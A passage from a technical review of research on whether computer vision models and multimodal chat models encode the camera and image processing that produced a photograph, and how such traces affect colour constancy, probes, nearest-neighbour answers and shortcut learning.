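If a light shifts a surface's colour by 10 units and the network's estimate is 2 units off, its constancy is 0.8. A network that doesn't correct for the light scores about 0. The researchers also altered the room to test what information DeepCC used.

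| Picture | Median accuracy | Median constancy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered room | 80% | 1 |
| Patches removed | 40% | 0.62 |
| Patches coloured as if under another light | not reported | 0.22 |
| Whole room under another light, object unchanged | 0% | below 0 |

The last row describes the kind of intervention needed to show reliance. The object's pixels stayed the same, but DeepCC's answer changed when the surroundings did. Its median colour error on these pictures was 11.4 units, almost the same as the 11.3 of the network trained under one light. DeepCC was using the surroundings to estimate the light, as people do, and the same pictures would fool people too.

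DeepCC also did better than ordinary white balance. Even dividing each channel by the true colour of the light, rather than an estimate, left a median error of 2.9 units, because light also bounces between the walls and the object. DeepCC's median error was 0, though it had the advantage of choosing from a list of chips, so it could be exactly right.

However, the room was the same in training and testing, so the network could learn the colours of its walls and patches and use them as references. It couldn't do this with a photograph of an unknown place. Copies of DeepCC from different training runs also used the room differently. Removing the patches lowered one copy's accuracy by 20% and another's by 60%. Every picture came from one simulated, noise-free sensor with the sensitivities of the human eye, so the experiment shows constancy across lights but not across cameras.

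### Why a model may need to know the camera

Real cameras do a version of this task when they estimate the colour of the light for white balance. Researchers score an estimate by the angle between the estimated and true RGB values of the light, and they take the true values from a colour chart in the picture. These true values depend on the camera as well as the light, because each sensor has its own spectral response.

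Suppose camera A's red channel is twice as sensitive as camera B's, and the same view has an average colour of (80, 50, 40) in A and (40, 50, 40) in B. A red flower reads (160, 25, 20) in A and (80, 25, 20) in B. The old grey-world method assumes that scenes are grey on average and divides each picture by its average colour. The flower becomes (2, 0.5, 0.5) in both, which removes the difference between the cameras. A trained model might instead have learned that daylight usually reads (80, 50, 40), as it does in camera A. If it gave that answer for camera B, its estimate of the light's colour would be off by an angle of about 19 degrees.

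Afifi, Barron and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cross-Camera Convolutional Color Constancy* that real sensors rarely differ only by a scale factor, so grey-world is not fully independent of the camera either. Trained methods are usually more accurate on the camera they were trained for because they have learned which light colours are likely in its images, but applying what they learned to another camera causes errors.

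A redder lamp and a more sensitive red channel both multiply the red values, so a single picture of unknown surfaces may not show which is responsible. C5, a method by Afifi and colleagues, therefore also takes in several unlabelled photographs from the same camera. One network uses the colours in all the photographs to generate the settings of a smaller network, which estimates the light. On one test set, C5 had a mean error of 2.24 degrees on a camera that was not used in training. The error rose to 2.97 degrees when the extra photographs came from a different camera. C5 thus needs information about the camera to estimate the scene's lighting accurately.

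The choice of extra photographs also matters. Colourful ones gave C5 a slightly lower error than dull ones, and in one picture from a Canon 550D its error was 5.34 or 8.14 degrees depending on which set it received. Kim, Afifi and colleagues (2025), in *CCMNet*, replaced the photographs with calibration matrices that most cameras already store. To make these, manufacturers photograph a colour chart under two standard lights, one orange and one bluish, and fit a 3×3 matrix for each that converts between the camera's colours and a standard colour space. For a light of temperature *t* in between, the camera blends the two:

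$$\mathbf{M}_t = g\,\mathbf{M}_{\text{low}} + (1-g)\,\mathbf{M}_{\text{high}}, \qquad g = \frac{1/t - 1/T_{\text{high}}}{1/T_{\text{low}} - 1/T_{\text{high}}}.$$

If a camera has matrices for 2,856 and 6,504 kelvin, the matrix for a light of 3,969 kelvin is an equal blend of the two. CCMNet uses the matrices to calculate how the camera would record 51 lights from 2,500 to 7,500 kelvin, and compresses the result into eight numbers that describe the camera. Kim and colleagues also created training pictures from imaginary cameras by blending the colours and matrices of two real ones. The table gives mean errors in degrees on three datasets whose cameras were absent from training.

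| Version of the network | Cube+ | Gehler-Shi | NUS-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 2.22 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Camera description only | 2.23 | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| Imaginary cameras only | 1.78 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Both | 1.68 | 2.23 | 2.32 |

Describing the camera to the network helped little on its own, probably because the network was trained on too few real cameras to learn what the eight numbers meant. Most of the improvement came from the imaginary cameras, which also depend on the calibration matrices.

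Calibration that blends matrices by colour temperature assumes that lights lie along a single line from orange to blue, but many LEDs don't. *Off the Planckian Locus* tested this method with hundreds of lights in a calibration box. For a Sony camera, blending two matrices left a mean colour error of 3.31 degrees, and adding a third matrix didn't help. A small network that used both dimensions of the light's colour reduced the error to 2.66 degrees. Even the best possible 3×3 matrix for each light left an error of 1.71 degrees.

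### Familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Two recent papers let us compare the same methods on familiar and unfamiliar cameras. *GCC* (2025) presents a method that uses an image generator to paint a colour chart into the photograph, then reads the light's colour from the chart's grey squares. *RL-AWB* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on two sets of night photographs, NCC, taken with one camera, and LEVI, taken with an iPhone and a Sony. FFCC, C4 and CLCC in the table are earlier trained methods. Each cell gives two errors in degrees, the first after training on other pictures from the same dataset and the second after training on a different dataset with different cameras. The first two columns give means and the night columns give medians.

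| Method | Gehler-Shi | NUS-8 | LEVI (night) | NCC (night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFCC | 1.61 → 3.91 | 1.99 → 3.19 | 2.33 → 4.44 | 2.40 → 7.54 |
| C4 | 1.35 → 2.73 | 1.96 → 2.28 | 1.04 → 3.09 | 1.66 → 5.85 |
| CLCC | 1.44 → 3.05 | 1.84 → 3.42 | – | – |
| GCC | 1.91 → 2.35 | 2.10 → 2.38 | – | – |
| RL-AWB | – | – | 3.01 → 3.03 | 1.98 → 1.99 |

Errors rose for every method in the first three rows, often by a factor of two or more. On Gehler-Shi, CLCC's error on unfamiliar cameras was about the same as the 3.07 degrees of the Grayness Index, an untrained method that looks for grey pixels, so CLCC lost what it had gained from training when the dataset changed.

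The cameras explain only part of the increase in error when a model is tested on a new dataset, because the scenes and lights change too. Kim and colleagues found that CCMNet's error on NUS-8 was 2.32 degrees when they left the whole dataset out of training, but 1.71 degrees when they left out only the camera being tested. The camera was new in both cases, but in the second the network had trained on pictures of the same set of scenes from the other seven NUS-8 cameras. GCC's error on NUS-8 was 2.10 degrees with familiar cameras and 2.03 with only the test camera left out, so the new camera alone did not measurably increase the error. Tests across datasets therefore tend to overstate how much a model depends on the sensor.

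RL-AWB's error barely changed between datasets. It finds grey pixels with a fixed statistical procedure, and training only teaches it to adjust two settings of that procedure. But it is less accurate than C4 when the training and test images come from the same dataset. On LEVI, its error was almost three times C4's when both had trained on LEVI, and about equal to C4's when both had trained on NCC. The bird-only classifier in the photography club has the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues chose several of RL-AWB's filtering thresholds separately for each dataset, which may partly explain why its error changed so little.

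GCC's robustness in good light did not carry over to the dark. When Lee and colleagues trained it on NCC and tested it on LEVI, its median error was 28.1 degrees. They attribute such failures to noise and to GCC having learned what lights look like from well-lit pictures.

### Reading depth and shape from frozen features

Researchers have also used probes, which test a model's internal features rather than its answers, to look for depth and for surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. In a widely used protocol from 2024, El Banani and colleagues kept each encoder frozen, trained a small read-out to predict depth or normals from its features, and checked whether features of the same physical point matched across views. Du and colleagues had reported in 2023 that small trained add-ons could extract maps of depth, normals, reflectance and shading from image generators. These add-ons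 alter the network's computations, so they give less direct evidence about the original features than a probe on a frozen encoder.

Later work has extended the protocol to video and to multiple views. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) trains a probe on frozen video generators to predict the 3D position of each visible point, its depth, and the position and direction of the camera. If the probe succeeds at all three, the same features contain information about both the scene and the camera. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) uses a probe to predict all surface directions in one shared frame, so a wall should keep the same direction when the camera moves. With the paper's multi-view features, the predicted directions were consistent across viewpoints. This result does not show whether they would also be consistent across different makes of camera.

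In *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026), small probes recovered geometric measurements of the scene from the frozen features of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. The models' text answers made poor use of this information, but fine-tuning recovered it without any change to the architecture. Stephanie Fu and colleagues had earlier found that performance dropped by 21.7% on depth and 45.5% on matching points between pictures when such models had to answer in text instead of through their visual features.

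The conclusion also depends on the choice of read-out. A large enough decoder can learn to work out depth from features that only loosely indicate it. *SeeSE3* (2026) argues that success with such a decoder shows that the features contain geometric information, but not that they are organised like physical space. It looks for a simple, regular change in the features as the camera moves and turns. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses linear probes on 14 frozen encoders and adds two controls. It puts all pictures of any one object in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the object. It also retrains each probe 1,000 times with shuffled labels to measure what it would score by chance.

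Neither control rules out that the probe depends on the camera. Suppose one feature of an encoder equals the distance to an object in metres, plus 1 if the picture came from a phone. A probe trained only on phone pictures learns to subtract 1 and predicts every distance perfectly. On pictures from another camera, its predictions are all 1 metre too short. The perfect score on phone pictures was real evidence that the feature contains depth information, but the feature also encodes which camera was used. A probe could fail in a similar way if it relies on lens blur, which indicates depth in pictures from a large camera but hardly at all in those from a phone. Training the probe on one camera and testing it on another, with the same scenes for both, would show whether it depends on the camera.

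### Do different models arrive at the same world?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images and texts are different projections of one underlying reality, so good models of either should recover the same structure.

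The main evidence comes from comparing which pictures different models represent as similar. Researchers find the pictures that each model represents most similarly to a given picture, then measure how many the models share. If model A's top three are an egret, a stork and a crane, and model B's are an egret, a stork and a boat, the overlap is two thirds. An image model and a text model can be compared the same way, using pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement rises as models become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

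Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise their similarity scores. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which items belonged together, recalculated the score each time, and compared the real score with the shuffled ones.

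After this correction, the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still overlapped in which items they placed close together, including when image models were compared with text models, but the distances between those items differed. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

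*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two families of measures differ in more than scale, since one compares which items are related and the other compares geometry. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that applying the correction to the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. They also note that the original hypothesis claims very strong agreement, while overlap between neighbours is a weak form of it.

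Even complete agreement between models would not show that they represent the scene itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the inference that models which converge must be converging on a single underlying reality. It suggests a more modest reading, in which they converge on the structure that generates their observations. For photographs, that structure includes cameras. Web photographs include millions of JPEG files, phone portraits with artificial blur, and animals photographed with long lenses, so two encoders trained on them could agree because both learned the same patterns in how photographs are taken and processed.

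Agreement between image and text models is better evidence for the scene, because a caption has no sensor noise or compression blocks. An image model that groups herons with egrets, as a text model does, has probably learned something about birds. But captions are still correlated with cameras, since people who write "heron" have often used a long lens. Neighbour overlap is also an average over many pictures, so two models can agree on most neighbours even if one also sorts the herons by camera.

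## Do vision models record which camera took a picture, and does it change their answers?

An encoder that groups pictures of herons by camera encodes the camera, but answers based on its output may not rely on that information. Researchers have tested for both encoding and reliance in small networks built for one task and in the large encoders used in many current vision systems.

### Shampoo bottles and five phones

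*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to train a network to tell which of two manufacturers had made a shampoo bottle from a photograph of its underside. The only reliable difference was how the manufacturers' printers formed the batch code, which even trained experts struggle to see. The two manufacturers' bottles had been photographed with different cameras, so a network could classify every training picture correctly by recognising the camera.

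To study this, the researchers collected 3,090 new pictures with five phones. Four people each used every phone to photograph equal numbers of bottles from the two manufacturers, in one room under controlled lighting. The researchers then left out some of these pictures to create a link between phone and manufacturer. The table gives the accuracy of three networks on test pictures from all five phones, in which phone and manufacturer were not linked.

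| Training pictures | ResNet34 | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five phones, both manufacturers | 97.4% | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| iPhone and Samsung only, both manufacturers | 95.7% | 94.5% | 89.3% |
| Manufacturer 1 from iPhone and Samsung, manufacturer 2 from Huawei and Redmi | 50.5% | 55.6% | 57.3% |

The last two training sets each contain four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer, so they are about the same size, and a lack of data can't explain the collapse in the last row. After training on the last set, ResNet34 assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to manufacturer 1 and almost every Huawei and Redmi picture to manufacturer 2, like the club's camera-only classifier. On the fifth phone, a Vivo, it was right 54% of the time, which is about chance. The network in the middle row was also tested on three unfamiliar phones and did well on them, so unfamiliar cameras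 did little harm here. The collapse came from the link between camera and label in the last training set.

Jackson and colleagues then trained networks to identify which phone took a picture, and removed possible clues one at a time. When they randomised the colours and brightness of the training pictures, ResNet34 still identified the right phone 99.2% of the time, so it didn't need a phone's typical tint. Training on the left halves of pictures and testing on the right halves also gave 99.2%. This is evidence against the sensor's fixed noise pattern being the clue, because that pattern differs from one part of the sensor to another. Lens distortion would shift the printed dots, but when the networks were given only the dots in black and white, four of the five did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. The fifth, VGG16, reached 38%, so the dots may hold a weak clue.

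One network identified the phone 95% of the time from a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. By elimination, the researchers suspect the cue is fine texture left by the phones' sharpening, filtering and compression, though they don't consider this conclusive. AlexNet and VGG16 received shrunken pictures, which would have lost some of this texture, and they did slightly better than the other networks in the linked condition.

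### Reading JPEG settings from frozen features

Recognising the phone helped those networks during training. Makers of general-purpose encoders don't plan any such reward, but Ramos and colleagues found that their encoders carry camera traces anyway. They tested 47 encoders from three training families:

- 24 vision-language encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions.
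- 11 supervised encoders, which learned to name the objects in labelled ImageNet pictures.
- 12 self-supervised encoders, including versions of DINO and MoCo, which learned without labels, by giving similar features to different altered copies of the same picture.

For the processing tests, the researchers gave each training picture a randomly chosen setting and trained a linear probe to name that setting from the encoder's features. There were six JPEG settings, combining quality levels of 75, 85 and 95 with two ways of storing colour. Pictures could also be half, equal to or double their original size, with four methods of interpolation in a separate test. Sharpening had three strengths, given by

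$$\text{sharpened} = \alpha \times \text{original} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{blurred},$$

with α equal to 1, 2 or 4. If a pixel has the value 120 and its blurred value is 100, it stays at 120 for α = 1 and rises to 140 for α = 2 and 180 for α = 4.

Using features from the best vision-language encoders, the probe predicted the JPEG setting, the sharpening and the resizing with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Guessing would give 17% for JPEG and 33% for the other two. The interpolation method was the hardest to predict, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% chance level. Since the researchers assigned the settings at random, the probe could not have inferred them from the picture's content.

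The traces also survive more processing than one might expect. ImageNet pictures had already been processed in unknown ways before the experiment, and each encoder typically shrinks and crops a picture to its own input size, often 224 pixels across. Neither step erased the difference between, for instance, a picture at its original size and one the researchers had first doubled in size.

### Covering the scene to find the camera

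Acquisition settings are harder to test because nobody can assign them at random to existing photographs. Ramos and colleagues therefore built FlickrExif, a set of 356,459 Flickr photos whose files still contained Exif data, the record of model and settings that a camera saves with each photo. They took 2,000 to 4,000 photos from each month between January 2000 and August 2024, with at most ten per photographer per month. No photographer appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe can't succeed by recognising one person's style or favourite places.

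A probe could still succeed by recognising the subject. Bird photographers often use long lenses, so a probe that detects birds would predict focal length well without any camera trace. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a frame around the edge, and the encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet classes. The probes did better on uncovered pictures, which suggests that the subject does help predict some settings and that the mask was needed. The mask may still leave some clues to the subject, such as a strip of sky or grass.

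With the mask in place, the probe chose among nine camera makers, so random guessing would be right 11.11% of the time. Its accuracy exceeded 20% with every vision-language encoder and 30% with some of them. It fell short of 20% with some supervised encoders and did not pass 30% with any self-supervised encoder. A probe that is right 30% of the time is still usually wrong, so the edge of a picture holds a faint trace of the camera maker but not enough to identify it reliably.

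These results come from a corrected version of the work. In the conference version, Ramos and colleagues masked 90% of each picture but used different resizing and cropping settings for different encoders. This probably made the comparison unfair, because the mask left only the edge of the picture visible, and cropping removes the edge. In the corrected version, they use the same crop for all encoders and apply the mask afterwards.

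The conference version reported that self-supervised encoders, SigLIP and most supervised encoders recovered much less about acquisition than the rest. In the corrected version, the gaps between families are narrower, and self-supervised encoders score best in some settings. The correction therefore broadens the evidence that encoders carry acquisition traces but weakens the case that vision-language training is responsible.

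Ramos and colleagues also used ImageNet-ES, a dataset whose makers rephotographed ImageNet pictures under varying settings. Probes in all three families predicted ISO, aperture and shutter speed well above chance from unmasked images. But ISO values in ImageNet-ES go up to 12,800, compared with 3,200 in FlickrExif, and such a wide range can make the differences plainly visible.

### When a picture's neighbours share its JPEG setting

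The probes show that vision models encode which camera took a picture. To test whether the models' answers depend on this information, Ramos and colleagues classified pictures by their nearest neighbours. For each ImageNet test picture, this method finds the ten training pictures with the most similar features and assigns a class by a vote among their labels. The method involves no further training, so the result depends directly on which pictures the encoder represents as similar.

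The researchers tested five arrangements, keeping the scenes fixed and changing only the processing. To see how the arrangements work, suppose an encoder gives two heron pictures a similarity of 0.80 and a heron and an egret 0.70, and adds 0.15 whenever two pictures have the same JPEG setting. The table shows the heron picture and the egret picture closest to a test picture of a heron.

| Arrangement | Training pictures of the same class | Training pictures of other classes | Heron | Egret | Nearest |
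|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | same setting as test picture | same setting | 0.95 | 0.85 | heron |
| All-diff | different setting | different setting | 0.80 | 0.70 | heron |
| Pos-same | same setting | different setting | 0.95 | 0.70 | heron |
| Neg-same | different setting | same setting | 0.80 | 0.85 | egret |
| Uniform | random setting | random setting | 0.95 | 0.85 | heron |

In the all-diff arrangement, every candidate loses the same 0.15, so their order doesn't change. Most robustness tests work this way, with training pictures in one condition and test pictures in another, so they would miss this encoder's dependence on JPEG settings. The neg-same arrangement reveals it because only the wrong candidates get the bonus.

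Stojnić and colleagues turn this into a measure of distraction:

$$\Delta_p = |A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}}|,$$

where *A* is the accuracy in each arrangement. Suppose that in the all-same arrangement, the best correct candidate leads the best wrong one by more than 0.15 for 60 of 100 test pictures and by less than 0.15 for another 20. For 10 more it trails by less than 0.15, and for the last 10 it trails by more. With a single nearest neighbour, the all-same accuracy is 80%. Pos-same arrangements rescue the 10 near misses and raise it to 90%, while neg-same ones lose the 20 narrow wins and lower it to 60%. The distraction is 30 percentage points, even though the all-diff accuracy is still 80%.

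The real encoders showed this pattern to different degrees. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method hardly mattered. In one of the most affected vision-language encoders, four of one test picture's ten nearest neighbours were of the right class in the all-same arrangement, eight in the pos-same and two in the neg-same, although the scenes were the same each time. The effect is much smaller in some networks. Stojnić and colleagues measured a distraction of 2 points for JPEG and 6 for resizing in a ResNet50 trained on computer-generated pictures, which they describe as comparable to that of a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

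### 730 scenes photographed twice

Re-saving a file is an easy intervention, but changing the camera is closer to what happens in use. Ramos and colleagues tested this with PairCams, their dataset of 730 pairs of smartphone and older-camera pictures. Both cameras took the picture from the same angle, with automatic exposure and white balance and no flash. In ten of the pairs, the "older camera" was apparently a 2013 Motorola phone, since the camera counts don't add up otherwise. A bigger limitation is that the results depend heavily on a few devices. An iPhone XR took about 40% of the smartphone pictures, and a Canon IXY 630 took 39% of the others.

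The test is a search. Given a smartphone picture of a teapot, say, the encoder has to find the older camera's picture of the same teapot among pictures of other things. In one version, the wrong candidates also come from older cameras. In the other, they come from smartphones, like the query. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the right picture comes first, and the distraction is again a difference:

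$$\Delta_a = |R_{\text{same}} - R_{\text{diff}}|.$$

"Same" here means that the wrong candidates share the query's type of camera.

All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong candidates shared the query's camera type. Vision-language encoders lost the most. Recall for one of them fell from almost perfect to below 0.85, so more than 15 of every 100 searches failed. In each failure, the encoder represented a smartphone picture of something else as more similar to the query than the older camera's picture of the same object.

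This comparison is well controlled because only the wrong candidates change between the two versions of the search. The two pictures of the teapot may differ in sharpness, colour or exact framing, but both versions use the same pair, so their similarity to each other stays the same. However, the test doesn't show which trace is responsible, and some differences between a 2008 compact camera and a 2022 phone are easy to see. It therefore supports a claim about the whole look of a camera's pictures, which is broader than the JPEG experiments' claim about invisible marks.

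### Differences between the training families

| | Vision-language | Supervised | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for JPEG, sharpening and resizing | highest, best above 80% | high for ConvNeXt networks | generally lowest |
| Probe for camera maker (chance 11%) | all above 20%, some above 30% | some below 20% | none above 30% |
| Share of ten nearest neighbours from the query's camera type | 59.0–70.0% | 53.1–57.1% | 54.1–58.3% |
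| Effect of processing on nearest-neighbour answers | largest | large for ConvNeXt networks | smallest |

The third row is for uncovered FlickrExif pictures, with cameras divided into smartphones and others. Its scores reflect both camera and content, since an encoder that groups bird pictures together will also group pictures from the large cameras used to take them. CLIP still scores higher than the other families, at 70.0%, but SigLIP's 59.0% is barely above the 58.3% of MoCo v3, a self-supervised encoder.

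Vision-language encoders are the most sensitive group in most of these tests, but the training method may not be the reason, because the training data differ too. Many vision-language encoders learned from huge collections of captioned web pictures, while most encoders in the other families learned from ImageNet. The network's design also seems to matter, since ConvNeXt networks rank high in both the vision-language and the supervised family. Ramos and colleagues suspect that self-supervised encoders are less sensitive because their training alters pictures heavily. SigLIP complicates that explanation, because some versions were trained without such alterations and still encode less about JPEG settings than other vision-language encoders.

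### Are the arrangements too extreme?

The pos-same and neg-same arrangements need a different training set for every test picture, which no real system has, and Ramos and colleagues call them extreme. The uniform arrangement is more realistic. Its accuracy is usually slightly above or below that of all-diff, and both are just below the all-same baseline. On this evidence, someone with a large, well-mixed collection has little reason to worry about which cameras took the pictures.

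The example above suggests why mixing works. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, so with six JPEG settings, roughly 210 pictures of each class share the test picture's setting. Every class gets the bonus, so the choice between them depends on the scene. The encoder still depends on the JPEG setting, but the dependence doesn't show in a collection this large and mixed. Mixing helps less in small collections. If a class has only five pictures, there is a (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, chance that none of them shares the test picture's setting, and some of the wrong classes will probably have a match and get the bonus.

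Nearest-neighbour voting may also exaggerate the danger for systems that train a classifier on top of an encoder. The vote uses all the features as they are, while a trained classifier can learn to give little weight to those that track the camera. Training favours this only if the pictures in each class come from a mix of cameras. Otherwise, training can make the classifier depend more on the camera, as it did with the shampoo bottles.

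That case also shows that an extreme arrangement can occur by accident, when different people or sites collect different classes with their own equipment. The harder version of the PairCams search arises in an even more ordinary way, when someone looks through their phone's album for a friend's camera picture of the same view, and the album has one picture from another camera among hundreds from the phone. The size of the problem therefore depends on how cameras and subjects are distributed in a collection, and can't be judged from an encoder's average accuracy.

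### Can chat models name the camera?

Multimodal chat models usually combine an image encoder with a language model that writes the answers. If camera traces reach the language model, it might be able to report them. In *CameraBench*, Fang and Chen (2025) asked seven models to choose between two sets of camera settings for each of 100 photos. GPT-4.5 chose correctly 86% of the time when all the settings differed, but only 48% to 51% of the time when just the aperture, ISO or exposure time differed, which is no better than guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did better on aperture, at 77%.

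The difference suggests that the models often relied on the scene. In one correct answer, Gemini reasoned that landscape photographers prefer wide lenses and small apertures, but this reasoning would apply equally to a landscape taken with other settings.

Newer models have not solved a related task. *MediaStormBench-CameraLog* (Mai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on frames from 330 professional video clips. The models had to name the camera's log curve, the formula that compresses a wide range of brightness into pixel values. Without reference material, they were right 6% to 20% of the time. Always answering D-Log, the most common curve, would score 16%. They named the camera's brand correctly 14% to 22% of the time, and always answering DJI would also score 16%.

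The models recognised DJI, a drone maker, in 71% of answers about D-Log clips, and Mai and colleagues point to aerial views as a likely clue. On clips from Nikon cameras that recorded a curve made by another company, RED, the models named the right brand in only 1% of answers. The models were using the scene to identify the camera, the reverse of the shortcut in the shampoo experiment.

A control with fixed scenes supports this. The researchers took six real frames and converted each to 11 different curves. A model that was always right would give each answer for one version in 11, or 9%. Instead, the models gave their most frequent answer for 55% to 89% of the versions of a frame and were right at most 8% of the time. The two GPT models repeated themselves partly because they often replied that the curve could not be determined, which is a reasonable answer. But the pixels did contain some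 information about the curve, since a small network trained only on synthetic pictures was right 45% of the time.

The chat models' encoders may still contain camera traces. A probe reads the features directly, while a chat model has to express them in words, and Stephanie Fu and colleagues found that this step loses a great deal of visual information. Log curves are also harder to identify than JPEG settings because a change of curve can look like a change of exposure. A model that can't name the camera may still rely on its traces, because they can change the model's answers about the scene.

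### Do their answers change with the settings?

In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) tested this with 37,558 real photographs of 100 simple arrangements of objects. They used one Canon camera under two levels of light and varied the shutter speed, ISO and aperture. Many combinations of settings give the same brightness. For example, halving the exposure time and doubling the ISO leaves a picture about as bright but adds some noise. They grouped such near-identical pictures of the same scene and checked whether 13 open chat models answered consistently when asked to name or count the objects.

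Their measure counts a group as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the scores is larger than their mean. On some questions, this was true of 10% to 20% of the groups even for the strongest models. The real inconsistency is probably higher. If each answer scores 1 or 0 and a share *p* of them is right, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is

$$\sqrt{(1-p)/p},$$

which is above 1 only when *p* is below one half. A model that is right on 3 of 10 near-identical pictures has a ratio of 1.53 and counts as inconsistent. One that is right on 7 of 10 has a ratio of 0.65 and doesn't, although its answers vary just as much. The models' answers therefore depend on camera settings in more cases than the measure reports. Because all the pictures came from one camera, the experiment can't show what happens when the sensor changes.

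Compression can also matter, at least for fine spatial judgements. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, asked nine chat models which of two marked points was closer to the camera, and saved the pictures at different JPEG qualities that people can hardly tell apart. The models' ranking changed considerably. On MME, a more general test of visual knowledge, only one pair of models swapped places. But rankings exaggerate small changes. Scores on the two-point test move in steps of 1.18 points, which implies only 85 questions, and several models were within one question of each other, so a single changed answer could reorder them.

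Larger tests found that compression has little effect on overall accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the pictures in two question sets, one of which, MMBench, depends strongly on seeing the picture. Across nine open models, between 64% and 91% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy on MMBench by at most 1 point. Even strong JPEG compression had a fairly small effect, but enlarging the picture by resampling or warping it could lower accuracy by up to 34 points. Some of those losses may have occurred because the alteration destroyed detail. The small losses are also hard to interpret, because changed answers can cancel out, as they did in the club's blended classifier.

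## Why does training make models depend on camera traces?

Training adjusts a network to give correct answers on the training pictures, regardless of which cues it uses. The network can therefore learn to rely on a camera trace that predicts the answer, especially if the trace is easier to learn than the scene. An early example comes from a task whose designers had already tried to prevent shortcuts.

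### Finding a patch's place on the lens

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted a network to learn about objects without human labels. They cut two square patches from the same photograph and had the network predict which of eight directions led from the first to the second. A network that recognises a cat's ear and a cat's paw should know that the paw is probably below. To stop the network from following a line or texture from one patch to the next, they left a gap of half a patch's width between them and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels.

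The network also learned to use chromatic aberration, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. In some cameras, the green part of an edge lies slightly closer to the centre of the picture than the red and blue parts, and the gap is widest in the corners. If green is shifted 3 pixels to the left in the first patch and 2 pixels to the left in the second, both patches must be to the right of the centre, with the second nearer to it. The network can therefore place the second patch to the left of the first without recognising anything in either.

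Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they checked which patches the network represented as similar. Some of the matches showed unrelated things but came from the same position in their photographs. To confirm the cause, they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates from the patch alone. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images exaggerates the network's success. But the top-10% error rose to 0.321 when the researchers suppressed the colour fringes, so the fringes provided much of the information about position.

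They suppressed the fringes by removing the part of each colour that lies along the axis from green to magenta. For a pixel **v** and the axis **a** = (−1, 2, −1), the new colour is

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}}\,\mathbf{a}.$$

One fix turns a greenish pixel (100, 130, 100) into the grey (110, 110, 110). The other keeps one randomly chosen colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with noise, which leaves no separation between channels to measure. With either fix, starting an object detector from the patch network raised the detector's average precision from about 40% to 46%.

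This shortcut arose because the lens itself ties colour to position and the model had to predict position, so it didn't depend on who had photographed what. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in newer self-supervised encoders such as DINO, which learn to match altered copies of the same picture. Both copies come from one camera, so its traces can help to match them. This would explain why such encoders are less sensitive to camera traces than others but not free of them, although they did not test it directly.

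Finding such shortcuts by hand takes luck, so Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained a second network to alter the pictures slightly in ways that made the first network's task as hard as possible. In their test, the first network had to turn small photographs the right way up. They shifted the colour channels to imitate chromatic aberration, which revealed each picture's orientation. A simple classifier trained on the first network's features then recognised only 19.3% of objects, compared with 81.8% without the colour shift. Adding the second network raised the 19.3% to 73.5%. Only the colour shift differed between the first two results, so the experiment shows that an easy cue can keep a network from learning about objects.

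### How closely do JPEG settings follow content?

When the task is to name objects, a camera trace helps only if the collection links it to the labels, as with the shampoo bottles. Stojnić and colleagues looked for such links in ImageNet, using a statistic called Cramér's V. It compares how often each pair of categories occurs together (*O*) with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated (*E*):

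$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(k-1)}\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}}.$$

Here *n* is the number of pictures and *k* is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. V is 0 when the variables are unrelated and 1 when the link is as strong as possible. The bird club has 475 heron pictures from the large camera and 25 from the phone, and the reverse for sparrows. Without a link, each of the four groups would have 250 pictures. Each group differs from that by 225, so the sum is 4 × 225²/250 = 810, and V is √(810/1,000), or 0.9.

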